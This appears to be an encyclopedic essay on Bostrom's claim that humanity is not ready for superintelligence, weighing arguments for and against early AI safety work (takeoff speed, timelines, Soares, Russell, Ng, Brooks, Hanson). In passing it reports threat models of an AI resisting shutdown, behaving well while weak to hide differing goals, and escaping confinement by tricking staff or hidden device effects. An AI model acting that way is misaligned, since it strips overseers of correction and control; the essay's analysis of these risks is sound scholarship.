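# Bostrom's claim that humanity is not ready for superintelligence, and the argument for starting AI safety work early

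## What Bostrom wrote and what it claims

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked how machines might reach that level, what they would do next and whether their makers could keep control of them. No machine came close to that level at the time. Bostrom was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. On the second-to-last page of his final chapter, he wrote that superintelligence is a challenge for which humanity is "not ready now and will not be ready for a long time." He also held something like the view that people should start work on the safety of such machines decades before anyone can build one, but the remark by itself doesn't establish that view.

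### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It is the stage before superintelligence. A chess program is not superintelligent, however well it plays, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems. A program good enough at AI research designs a better version of itself, that version designs a still better one, and within a short period the system's ability goes from modest to far beyond human level.

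Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He writes its speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. When it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. Bostrom admits that the expression is only qualitative, since nobody has units for either quantity. He argues that at some point the system itself may do most of the design work, and optimization power would then grow with the system's ability. He also thinks recalcitrance could well be low around the human level. For these reasons he concludes that a slow takeoff is improbable, while conceding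 that a change so large and quick has no precedent "outside myth and religion."

Bostrom's "control problem" is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. He divides the methods into those that limit what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and those that shape its goals, which is the part of the problem called alignment.

Timelines are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. In 2014, Bostrom reported a set of expert surveys whose combined median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought these answers put too little weight on late dates. The respondents also gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance of following within thirty, but he leaned toward a shorter gap. He therefore thought that human-level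 AI might take a long time to arrive and that superintelligence might follow very soon after.

### The children and the bomb

The book's last chapter is titled "Crunch time." Most of it is sober advice on what to do under deep uncertainty, such as studying the strategic situation, building a base of people and donors who take the future seriously, and making technical progress on safety. The tone changes in the closing pages, where Bostrom compares people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb," with far more power than their conduct can justify. He says directly afterward that humanity is not ready for superintelligence, and then admits that nobody has much idea when the bomb will go off.

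Bostrom doesn't think humanity can protect itself the way a child who finds a bomb should, by putting it down, leaving the room and fetching an adult. In his analogy there are many children, each with a trigger, and he writes that the chance that all of them will have the sense to stop is "almost negligible." Running away would not help because the blast would reach everywhere, and there is no adult to fetch.

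The point about triggers is about arithmetic. Suppose twenty groups could each build the dangerous system, and each is independently 95% likely to refrain. The chance that all twenty refrain is 0.95 to the power of twenty, or about 36%, so restraint by nearly every group is not enough. But this calculation assumes that the groups decide independently and that none of them can stop another, and Bostrom's own earlier chapters are less bleak. In discussing takeoff, he notes that a state that saw a project nearing success could nationalize it or shut it down, and he spends part of another chapter on international collaboration. The image of the children leaves out those possibilities. It is best read as a reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough, not as an argument that nobody can stop the technology.

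Bostrom recommends a "bitter determination to be as competent as we can," like that of students before an exam on which everything depends. He adds that he is not prescribing fanaticism, and that the intelligence explosion may be many decades away.

### Three claims that the remark runs together

Sites such as Quotewise reprint the passage about the bomb without the rest of the chapter, and a reader can interpret the excerpt in at least three ways.

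One of Bostrom's claims, that humanity is unprepared for superintelligence, is descriptive. Anyone can check it at a given date by looking at what methods exist for controlling advanced AI and what institutions are ready to use them.

Another is a claim about lead time, which is how long before superintelligence arrives safety work must begin to be finished in time. The claim is that preparation takes longer than the warning we will get. This can be false even if the description of humanity as unprepared is true. A town without flood defences is unprepared, but if sandbags take a week to lay and forecasters can see the flood a month ahead, the town can wait.

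The last claim is about priority, that safety work should start now. People could spend the same effort and money on something else, so this claim needs more support than a comparison of durations.

Bostrom never sets out the whole argument as a list. With the premises that he supplies in different parts of the book, it runs roughly like this:

1. People may build a superintelligence this century, and nobody can say when.
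2. If its makers have not solved the control problem, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale.
3. The makers must have a solution in place before the first such system exists, because afterwards the system could prevent them from correcting it.
4. Nobody has a solution now, and nobody will have one for a long time.
5. The time that it takes to find a solution and put it in place may exceed the notice that people get.
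6. Work that people do before the notice comes would bring the solution nearer.
7. The reduction in risk is worth more than what the same people and money could achieve elsewhere.
8. So people should start the work now.

The remark combines premise 4, the claim that we are unprepared, with a forecast that we will remain so "for a long time." That forecast supplies only half of the lead-time claim, because the remark includes no estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. If superintelligence were three centuries away and preparation took one, the remark would be true and nobody would need to hurry.

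Bostrom argues that a solution is needed in advance because good behaviour in small-scale trials would be poor evidence of good behaviour later. Engineers usually rely on such trials to learn whether a machine is safe, but a system that can plan strategically, and whose goals differ from those of its makers, has a reason to behave well while it is weak. The first system to reach superintelligence would therefore need a working control method already built in.

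The lead-time claim depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom writes, "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place." In a slow one, there is time to try different approaches, train experts and negotiate treaties, and he expects most earlier preparations to become obsolete as better solutions appear. A reader who expects a slow takeoff can therefore agree with Bostrom about nearly everything else and still see little use in starting early. Bostrom also thought that AI might give hardly any warning before takeoff, because attempts to build a general intelligence could keep failing until somebody added the last missing component. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* later restated the lead-time claim and applied it to politics as well as engineering. It argues that some remedies, such as agreements to share power after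 AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts.

Waiting for a clear sign is safe only if the time between the sign and the dangerous system's arrival is at least as long as the safety work takes. If no sign comes, the risk of finishing too late is the probability that the system arrives before the work is done. On the survey medians above, a safety programme that began in 2014 and needed eight years would have had a 10% chance of finishing after the arrival of human-level AI. One that needed twenty-six years would have had a 50% chance. A person can therefore think that AGI is most likely decades away and still worry about starting late. Bostrom does not make this calculation, and his own later dates would probably lower both figures, as would using the arrival of superintelligence instead of AGI.

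The fable at the front of the book fits this reasoning better than the bomb metaphor does. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl egg and raise an owl as a helper. One of them, Scronkfinkle, says they should first learn to tame owls. An elder replies that finding an egg is hard enough, so they should begin with that, and most of the flock flies off to look. The two or three who stay behind find taming very difficult, "especially in the absence of an actual owl to practice on." Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle, but he gives the elder a fair point. The difficulty of learning without an owl casts doubt on premise 6, that early work brings a solution nearer.

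Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on his later premises, as another argument in the book shows. Bostrom reports this argument, from Eric Drexler's writings on molecular nanotechnology, without endorsing it. In this argument, the risks of a technology are great, and reducing them will take a period of serious preparation. But society will prepare only when it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only when a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that begins earlier starts from a weaker technical base and so takes longer to succeed, which leaves more time for preparation. Therefore people should begin building at once. The danger and the need for preparation are the same as in Bostrom's argument, but the advice is nearly the opposite because the two arguments differ on whether people can prepare usefully before the technology is visibly on its way.

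### What Bostrom did not claim

In his preface, Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is near, or that anyone can predict its date with precision. He thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would come sometime this century. He also expected many of his points to be wrong. He claimed more firmly that the other views on offer were worse, including the "null hypothesis" that people can safely ignore the prospect for the time being.

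A year later he was also more cautious about how hard the problem was. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, a short answer to the website Edge's annual question, said that recent work made the control problem look harder than one might have supposed. But he allowed that it was early days, and that there might be an easy solution or things might go well without any special effort. This fits poorly with the flat prediction that humanity would not be ready for a long time, because if the problem might be easy, readiness might come quickly. The hedged version is probably the better guide to what he believed. He still thought the problem was worth working on then, partly so that able people would already be in place when its nature became clearer.

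Bostrom's view of delay depends on whose interests count. In the book he judges faster progress toward machine intelligence to be probably bad on an impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as existing ones. He notes that a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, favours speed, and he returned to this idea in a 2026 paper.

### Forerunners and first reception

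Others had raised the worry before Bostrom, although he found it surprising how few of the founders of AI had shared it. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that programmers should build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, and Bostrom treats the self-improving program as a variation on that idea. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to intervene, and said that people had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into such machines. I. J. Good, a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 1970 Good was calling for an association to deal with the dangers, so the proposal to organize early predates Bostrom's book by more than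 four decades.

The book was unusually popular for its subject. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reported that it was a *Times* best-seller, that Bill Gates recommended it, and that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit regarded it as important. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex." Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, likened the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, in an interview reproduced in *Superintelligence 29*, a post for an online reading group on the book. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, collected more specific objections. The economist Robin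 Hanson argued that innovation is too widely spread for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds it up, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might prevent much higher intelligence. All three objections were doubts about the explosion, so they bear on how much notice people would get. Newspaper columnists mostly pointed to the limits of the AI of the day. Brundage replied that this missed the point, because the problem could be decades away and still be large enough to deserve serious research at once. Musk had by then given $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million was to go toward a centre under Bostrom.

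## The case for starting long before the technology arrives

Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but many unsolved problems can wait. Bostrom and those who agree with him give several reasons for starting work on this one early. Some hold only if takeoff is fast, while others would hold even if it lasted decades.

### Why a few years can matter

Bostrom opens his last chapter with a colleague's joke about the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics: the medal shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and that he didn't do it. Bostrom uses the joke to question how much such discoveries are worth. If one mathematician had not proved a theorem, another would probably have proved it later, so her contribution is that people have the theorem sooner. Bostrom argues that this is often worth little, unless somebody puts the result to use at once or builds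 urgent further work on it.

A safety method that developers must have before they build a superintelligence is different. Bostrom makes the comparison only in words, but two simple formulas capture it:

ordinary result: value = benefit per year × years gained

result with a deadline: value = what is at stake × probability that the deadline falls within the years gained

Suppose a research group's work would make a safety method ready in 2040 instead of 2050. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, the method will be ready in time only because of that work. The work makes no difference if superintelligence arrives in 2035, before the method is ready, or in 2060, when it would have been ready anyway.

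Bostrom adds that a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced minds, would answer the old questions of science and philosophy better than anyone alive can. People can therefore leave many of those questions to their successors, but they need to solve the control problem before they build a superintelligence, because without a solution they couldn't trust it.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, a blog post on Bostrom's book, the mathematician Häggström (2014) defended this reasoning to his colleagues but found a puzzle in it. Two groups had announced proofs of the same well-known conjecture on the same day. Suppose that without them the proof would have taken another ten years. On Bostrom's measure, each group's work had no value, since the other group's proof would have appeared that day anyway, yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years. The puzzle mostly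 disappears if we value research before we know how it turns out. If two groups each have an independent 50% chance of meeting a deadline, the chance that at least one meets it is 75%. The second group adds 25 percentage points, although one of the two will look redundant if both succeed.

A commenter on Häggström's post raised a more practical objection, that nobody can tell in advance when people will need a result. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a century-old result about matrices, helped Google's founders rank web pages. Mathematicians could have proved it fifty years later without harm, but not two hundred years later. Häggström replied that researchers always have to choose their problems under uncertainty. That is true, and AI safety researchers at least know what event they are preparing for, though it is much harder to know which results will help when it comes.

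### What ten years of delay costs

An invented example shows how the deadline argument works when the date is unknown. Suppose the safety work takes 25 years, and the first system that requires it has a 10% chance of arriving by year 10, 25% by year 20 and 50% by year 35, with the probability rising evenly between those dates. A programme that starts now finishes in year 25 and has about a 33% chance of being too late. One that starts ten years from now finishes in year 35 and has a 50% chance of being too late. The delay raises that chance by about 17 percentage points, which is the probability that the system arrives between years 25 and 35.

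The median arrival date in this example is 35 years away. A planner who relied only on the median and delayed a 25-year programme by ten years would finish too late half the time. Even if the programme started at once, it would finish too late in one case out of three.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how long the work takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), one of the few attempts at an estimate, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if somebody had built a superintelligence that year, and assumes that each further year of research would lower the chance by about one percentage point. At that rate the risk would approach zero after about fifty years. Both numbers are guesses, and the steady decline is a simplifying assumption. The model is still useful because, unlike in the example above, unfinished work lowers the risk. A ten-year head start lowers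 it by ten percentage points if superintelligence arrives between year ten and year fifty, and by less if it arrives sooner. So a person can reject an all-or-nothing deadline and still favour an early start.

Bostrom himself took this softer view in his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Amara transcript), arguing that the more of the control problem people solve in advance, the better the odds of a good outcome.

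### When there is no time to respond

In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. Bostrom thinks that even if the takeoff lasted days, they could take only simple actions, such as opening the "nuclear suitcase," or actions they had planned and programmed in advance.

Bostrom is nearly as pessimistic about a moderate takeoff of months or years. People could respond, but they wouldn't have time to create new political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols, so they would have to rely on existing ones. Even a takeoff of a year or two would be too short for most new institutions. The argument for starting early therefore doesn't depend on a machine overtaking humanity in an afternoon, which many readers find absurd and Bostrom grants can seem fanciful.

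Bostrom expects rapid progress partly because he thinks people misjudge the scale of intelligence. They picture a village idiot at one end and a physicist such as Edward Witten at the other. In his TED talk, Bostrom puts both close together on a much longer scale, which starts at zero and passes through mice and chimpanzees. On this view, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the village idiot, and then only moments to pass Witten.

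Another reason to start early is that an AI system's performance could rise suddenly. A hypothetical system might combine specialized problem-solving techniques with a general reasoner. As long as the general reasoner gives worse answers than the specialized techniques, improving it does nothing for the system's performance. Once its answers are better, the whole system improves as fast as the reasoner does. An outside observer would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden rise, even though the programmers had worked at the same pace throughout. This example shows that a jump is possible, not that it is likely.

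### Only one chance

Bostrom writes in his preface that it looks as if "we will only get one chance" to solve the control problem, because a superintelligence could stop its makers from correcting it.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell responds to the usual objection that people could switch the machine off. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with almost any objective would have a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it will fail to achieve the objective if they do. Russell compares the hope of simply switching it off to the hope of beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by simply putting stones on the right squares.

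Bostrom gives similar answers in his talk. People may depend on the system too heavily to turn it off, as they now depend on the internet. He does not trust confinement either. Human hackers regularly find bugs in secure software, and they trick staff to reach computers that have no network connection. A confined system could also offer a design for a useful device with a hidden second effect.

If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were also the last, safety work would probably take longer, and more would depend on it. Engineers learn a great deal from failure. When a bridge collapses, investigators find the cause and the next bridge is better. AI researchers would have to learn beforehand by other means, such as theory or experiments on weaker systems, which are usually slower and less reliable.

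### Research that more people cannot speed up

Governments often deal with a late start by spending more money and hiring more people. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, doubted that this would work for AI safety. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, set out a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

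- 900 person-years consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time.
- 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

The four long pieces can run side by side, so the project takes at least 25 years. Forty people could finish it in that time, with four taking one long piece each and the other thirty-six doing five short pieces each, one after another. A staff of a thousand would also take 25 years.

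Soares wrote the model to criticize researchers who speed up AI development and justify this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away and such research brings it two years closer, the project has only 24 years and fails, even if the same research also completed all 900 person-years of the short pieces. The arithmetic also supports starting early, because a project that waits two of the 26 years has 24 left and fails too.

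Soares thinks finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimization takes longer than any other part of the research. In his reading of history, technical fields often build on slightly wrong ideas. A new generation then learns the resulting techniques while still young enough to find a better way of seeing the problem. He sees this pattern in the development of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. Observing how existing AI systems behave is much easier to divide up than this conceptual work, because many people can make observations at the same time.

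Soares invented the 25-year figure and says his real model is more complicated. The historical pattern is a reasonable argument that new concepts can take decades to develop. His conclusion also requires that AI safety depend on such concepts, and the pattern is weaker evidence for that.

### People and agreements

An early start also gives people time to enter the field, which was part of Bostrom's case in 2015. He thought the field mainly needed people trained in mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy. In his talk the same year, he conceded that some parts of a solution may have to wait until developers know the details of the system in which they will build it. Even then, people who had already spent ten years on the problem could start on those parts at once, without first having to learn the subject.

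Recruitment is a reason to start early even if all the early research turns out to be wrong. But it justifies a smaller effort than an all-out attempt to solve the control problem. A field needs interesting problems and steady salaries to keep good people, and it can provide those with far fewer people and much less money.

Bostrom thinks cooperation is also easier to arrange early. When nobody knows which project will reach superintelligence first, each has a selfish reason to agree that everyone should share the benefits. As superintelligence gets closer, the leading projects learn that they are ahead and have less reason to agree. He suggests that firms adopt a "windfall clause," a promise that any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year, will go to all of humanity. A firm that thinks it will almost certainly never earn that much gives up practically nothing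 by signing.

Bostrom also describes a mathematical model of a race between AI teams, and there too the teams take more risks as they learn more. A team that knows only its own ability takes extra risks if that ability is low. When all the teams know one another's abilities, they take extra risks if they are close in ability, and the race becomes even more dangerous. The model doesn't cover whether teams would sign an agreement, only how carefully they work, but it gives another reason to settle terms while the outcome is uncertain.

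Bostrom proposed starting with a moral norm, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and turning it into law and treaties later. He did not conclude that governments should have negotiated a treaty in 2014. A formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to set up before many more people took superintelligence seriously, and it might speed up AI development.

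### Russell's asteroid

The best-known short version of the argument is Russell's reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argues that when to start worrying about a serious problem depends on how long a solution takes to prepare, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found in 2019 that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to act. An emergency project would start at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

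Russell also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are spending heavily on making AI more capable. He suggests comparing this to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. TIME's short profile *Stuart Russell* retells a third comparison from *Human Compatible*, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

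These comparisons are a good reason not to put off a problem simply because it is decades away, but they do less to show that early work on AI would succeed. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and estimate its size, so engineers would know what they had to move. In 2019 nobody could describe the design of a superintelligence or say when one would arrive. An early start is more attractive because the deadline might be close, but less attractive because the work might be for the wrong kind of machine.

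Ng's defenders could say that people should start when the design becomes clearer. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* had some sympathy with this, but argued that while overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming, the point when safety research becomes practical might be hard to recognize and might come too late. If, as a related claim holds, there will be no clear warning before AGI arrives, waiting for one would be even riskier.

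### If takeoff is slow

A slow takeoff would remove the need to have everything ready in advance, and critics have attacked Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* rejects his suggestion that one missing insight might take AI from below human level to far above it. It argues that sixty years of slow and steady progress and the complexity of human intelligence make this grossly implausible. This is a strong objection to the idea that a single insight could be enough, but it doesn't rule out a moderate takeoff.

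How much a slower takeoff helps depends on how long the gap after AGI is compared with the safety work. Suppose the dates in the earlier example are for AGI, and the system that requires the safety work comes ten years later. A programme that starts now is then too late in about 18% of cases, and one that starts in ten years is too late in 33%. Both risks are much lower than before, but a ten-year delay still adds almost as much risk as it did in the earlier example. People who waited until AGI arrived would have ten years for a 25-year job. If the gap lasted decades, as in Bostrom's slow takeoff, they might have enough time.

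Another hope is that safe AI systems will do some of the work. A commenter on Soares's post called this "alignment escape velocity." Researchers would use each generation of safe AI to help align the next, more capable one, so they would not need a complete theory at the start. This works only as long as safety methods stay ahead of the systems, and the commenter thought it would probably require developers to agree not to build anything they didn't know how to align. Someone who favours an early start can reply that such an agreement also takes time to prepare.

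Researchers may not be able to rely on a gap between understanding what AGI will consist of and the arrival of strong superintelligence. One commenter valued each doubling of that gap at roughly 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Another replied that the gap is probably negative, because he expected people to build a superintelligence before they understood what was in it. This could happen if a program produced the design by random variation and selection. A long takeoff would then give researchers more years with the system, but they might still be unable to understand it.

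### If mistakes can be corrected

If people can correct a superintelligence after it goes wrong, researchers can learn from failure in the usual way, and the claim that they have only one chance is false. They might even learn faster by waiting. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that people who reason from first principles without feedback from reality tend to be wildly wrong. The arguments about recruitment and slow conceptual research would still hold if correction were possible, but much less would be at stake.

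Russell replies that accidents can do great harm even when people recover from them. He points to nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 led several countries to give up the technology. From 1990 to 2010, the industry added capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. High costs and weak demand also held back construction, so the accidents probably explain only part of the slowdown. But nuclear power is a fair example of how a failure that people survive can deprive them of much of a technology's benefit.

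The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the safety culture of advanced societies would take care of any serious risk from AI. Russell answered that such a culture, when it works, consists of people looking for possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. Even a society that relies on correcting problems needs someone to work out beforehand what to look for.

Bostrom's supporters have a more basic reply, based on his point that good behaviour in trials may be misleading. They can agree that people will be able to correct weak systems and will learn from doing so. The disagreement is about whether those lessons will still apply to the first system that can resist correction. Years of working with weak systems will help people prepare for that system if the lessons mostly carry over, but may give them false confidence if they don't.

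### If the research runs in parallel

The objection to Soares is that his examples come from mathematics and theory, where people have to work in sequence more than almost anywhere else. A commenter on his post pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* likewise assumes that many researchers can work on parts of the alignment problem at once, although each may become less productive as the field grows.

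One person replied to the commenter that alignment is not yet an engineering problem. Nobody knows how to do it even in principle, so there is no specification to give thousands of engineers. Once somebody finds a workable framework, many people could build on it at the same time. This division of the work is sensible, but accepting it means giving up part of Soares's case, because only the first stage has to start early, and that stage may need only a few people. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have tried to model which kinds of work benefit most from being done early.

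The earlier example shows how long the first stage has to be to matter. Suppose again that the work takes 25 years and that the system may arrive at any point, with no grace period afterward. One group starts now with an ordinary staff and finishes in year 25. Another waits ten years and then hires twice as many people. If the larger staff can do everything in half the time, it finishes in year 22 or 23, and waiting was the better choice. If five years of the work can't be hurried, the two groups finish together, and if more than five can't be, the early group finishes first. If more than fifteen can't be, the late group finishes later however many people it hires.

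Soares's argument is also in tension with the prediction of a fast takeoff, because developing AI is research too and the same bottlenecks could slow it down. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes what could happen once AI systems do AI research. If adding more of them always helps, nothing in this account limits technological growth. If running more of them in parallel brings diminishing returns, explosive growth is slower, and a hard enough limit prevents it. Epoch AI adds that automation could speed up research in other ways. For instance, AI systems might improve their judgement about which experiments to run much faster than people can.

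Anyone who expects both a fast takeoff and slow safety research therefore has to explain why only the safety research would be slow. Soares's commenters suggest that the basic ideas for building AGI may already exist, so developers mostly need to scale them up, while safety researchers are still looking for theirs. That is possible, but it depends on the current state of both fields, and either could change.

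A slow takeoff and parallel research weaken the case for an early start much more together than separately. Suppose the system that requires the safety work arrives ten years after AGI, and all 25 years of the work can be divided among more researchers. People could then wait until AGI arrived, hire two and a half times as many researchers and finish just in time. If adding researchers can't shorten five of the 25 years, they would need four times as many. If it can't shorten ten or more, no number of researchers hired when AGI arrives would be enough.

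## The case that it was too early, or the wrong thing to prepare for

Critics of early safety work can argue that superintelligence is too far away to bother with, or that nobody yet knows enough to do anything useful about it, however near it is. People often make both claims at once, but fast progress in AI counts only against the first. It may even support the second, if the machines people end up building are unlike those early researchers had in mind. Other critics think it is a mistake to expect a sudden superintelligence, and that anyone preparing for one is therefore preparing for the wrong thing.

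### Overpopulation on Mars

Russell's asteroid example answered a comparison by Ng, who gave his reasons in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview. Ng said that Mars might one day have terrible pollution and overcrowding, but that it is "just not productive to work on that right now." He thought malevolent AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. When the interviewer asked about the next forty years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had processed more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in some other way. He worried more about jobs, because he thought machines might displace workers much faster than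 industrialization had displaced farm workers.

He repeated the Mars line at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). In *Stanford's Robot Makers*, an undated Stanford News interview, he again said that AI with general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

Ng's inference that early work on the danger is useless because the danger is far off is weak. His remark about algorithms is a better argument for the same conclusion. If human-level AI needs methods that nobody had invented by 2015, researchers at that time could not study how to make those methods safe, even if somebody was going to invent them in 2020.

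Two months earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had argued for beginning research, even though its two authors expected human-level AI to arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. They thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. This answers anyone who thinks AI is forty years away. It doesn't answer Ng if he is right that AI is centuries away, because there would be plenty of time to start later. The two authors also pointed to lists of studies that people could begin at once, but a list doesn't show that the results will apply to future algorithms. Toby Ord calls this difficulty nearsightedness: the further off a problem is, the more likely early work on it is to be misdirected.

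Ng also said that he saw no path for current software to "turn evil," and that few people he talked to thought AI was on its way to consciousness. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on AI being evil or conscious. The World Economic Forum article describes the destruction of humanity as a possible side effect of a machine's actions, without any wish to harm anyone.

### The machines that would come first

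Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made a much fuller case in an essay on seven common errors in predictions about AI. Brooks (2017) accepted that AGI is possible in principle but thought it was much further away than most commentators did. He wrote that no existing program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and that a machine able to improve its own design was a long way beyond that.

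One of the seven errors Brooks describes is the Hollywood scenario, in which the world stays as it is except for one new invention. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks thinks people who fear superintelligence make the same mistake when they picture it arriving in today's world. He expects many lesser machines to come first. There would be annoying and grumpy machines, then belligerent ones, long before anyone built one that wanted to get rid of people. People would change the machines and the world around them along the way.

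Earlier, weaker machines are reassuring only if they show their faults, as a grumpy machine would. Bostrom fears machines that behave well while they are weak, and even a long series of those would teach people very little about how a powerful one would behave.

Brooks suspects that alignment researchers found an interesting problem and then used their reputations to promote it as urgent. He calls a mathematical proof that a machine shares human goals "a vain hope," since large teams cannot prove in several years that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He adds that people lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them.

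His point about proof is a fair objection to one line of research, but it doesn't apply to the others, such as experiments on weak systems. His example of horses is weaker, because people could always outwit a horse. Russell uses animals to argue the opposite, saying that chimpanzees survive only because a more intelligent species allows them to.

Brooks's complaint that people treat superintelligence as magic is harder to answer. Suppose a time traveller handed Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would not know its limits. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he would not guess that it needs charging. Brooks thinks that people who argue about superintelligence are in the same position. When he doubts what such a machine could do, they tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and no evidence could refute that. He is right that this is a bad argument, but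 not knowing a machine's limits is an equally poor reason to be confident that it is harmless.

Brooks is also wary of extrapolating trends. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate a $400 iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone held 256 and cost more. Brooks says that deep learning, the method behind the AI successes of the time, was an isolated event that took thirty years to prepare and that nobody predicted. He uses this to warn against expecting more such events on a schedule. But it also supports Bostrom's claim that advances in AI might come with little notice, because specialists who did not foresee this one may not foresee another.

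Brooks has hardly changed his mind about the pace. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dated forecasts he made in 2018 had held up well and had, if anything, been too optimistic. He had expected something new and big in AI no earlier than 2023, but he admits that he had no idea it would be large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. He also credits coding assistants with real progress in what he calls a narrow field, the same one from which he took his 2017 example of the one-page program.

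In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July, Brooks kept to his forecast that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. A month later, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argued that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than fifty years of continuous use at scale to do so. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these cycles, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking that this time is different.

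Most of the 2018 forecasts are about cars, robots and rockets, and none gives a date for machines that do AI research. They are good evidence that products spread slowly, but much weaker evidence about how fast the most capable systems improve. Slow adoption protects people only from machines that can't do great harm until businesses have widely adopted them.

Brooks now predicts that developers will have to surround LLMs with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in," and that for most applications nobody has invented these mechanisms yet. His examples of what needs controlling are made-up legal precedents and library calls, so he has not come to share Bostrom's fears. The prediction fits his older view that people learn to control a technology once it exists.

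### Saving the money for later

Robin Hanson objects that people will be able to do the work better later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should usually wait to plan for a problem until it has shown itself in substantial form. There can be exceptions, but anyone who wants an early start has to argue that AI is one. According to the summary in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, which dates the interview to September 2019, he also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He doubted that people needed to coordinate on anything big ahead of time, which is the opposite of Bostrom's view about agreements.

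Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, gave two reasons for waiting. The first is that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they work, and in 2022 nobody had such detail about the AI systems that might one day be dangerous. The second is that money invested now, rather than spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later.

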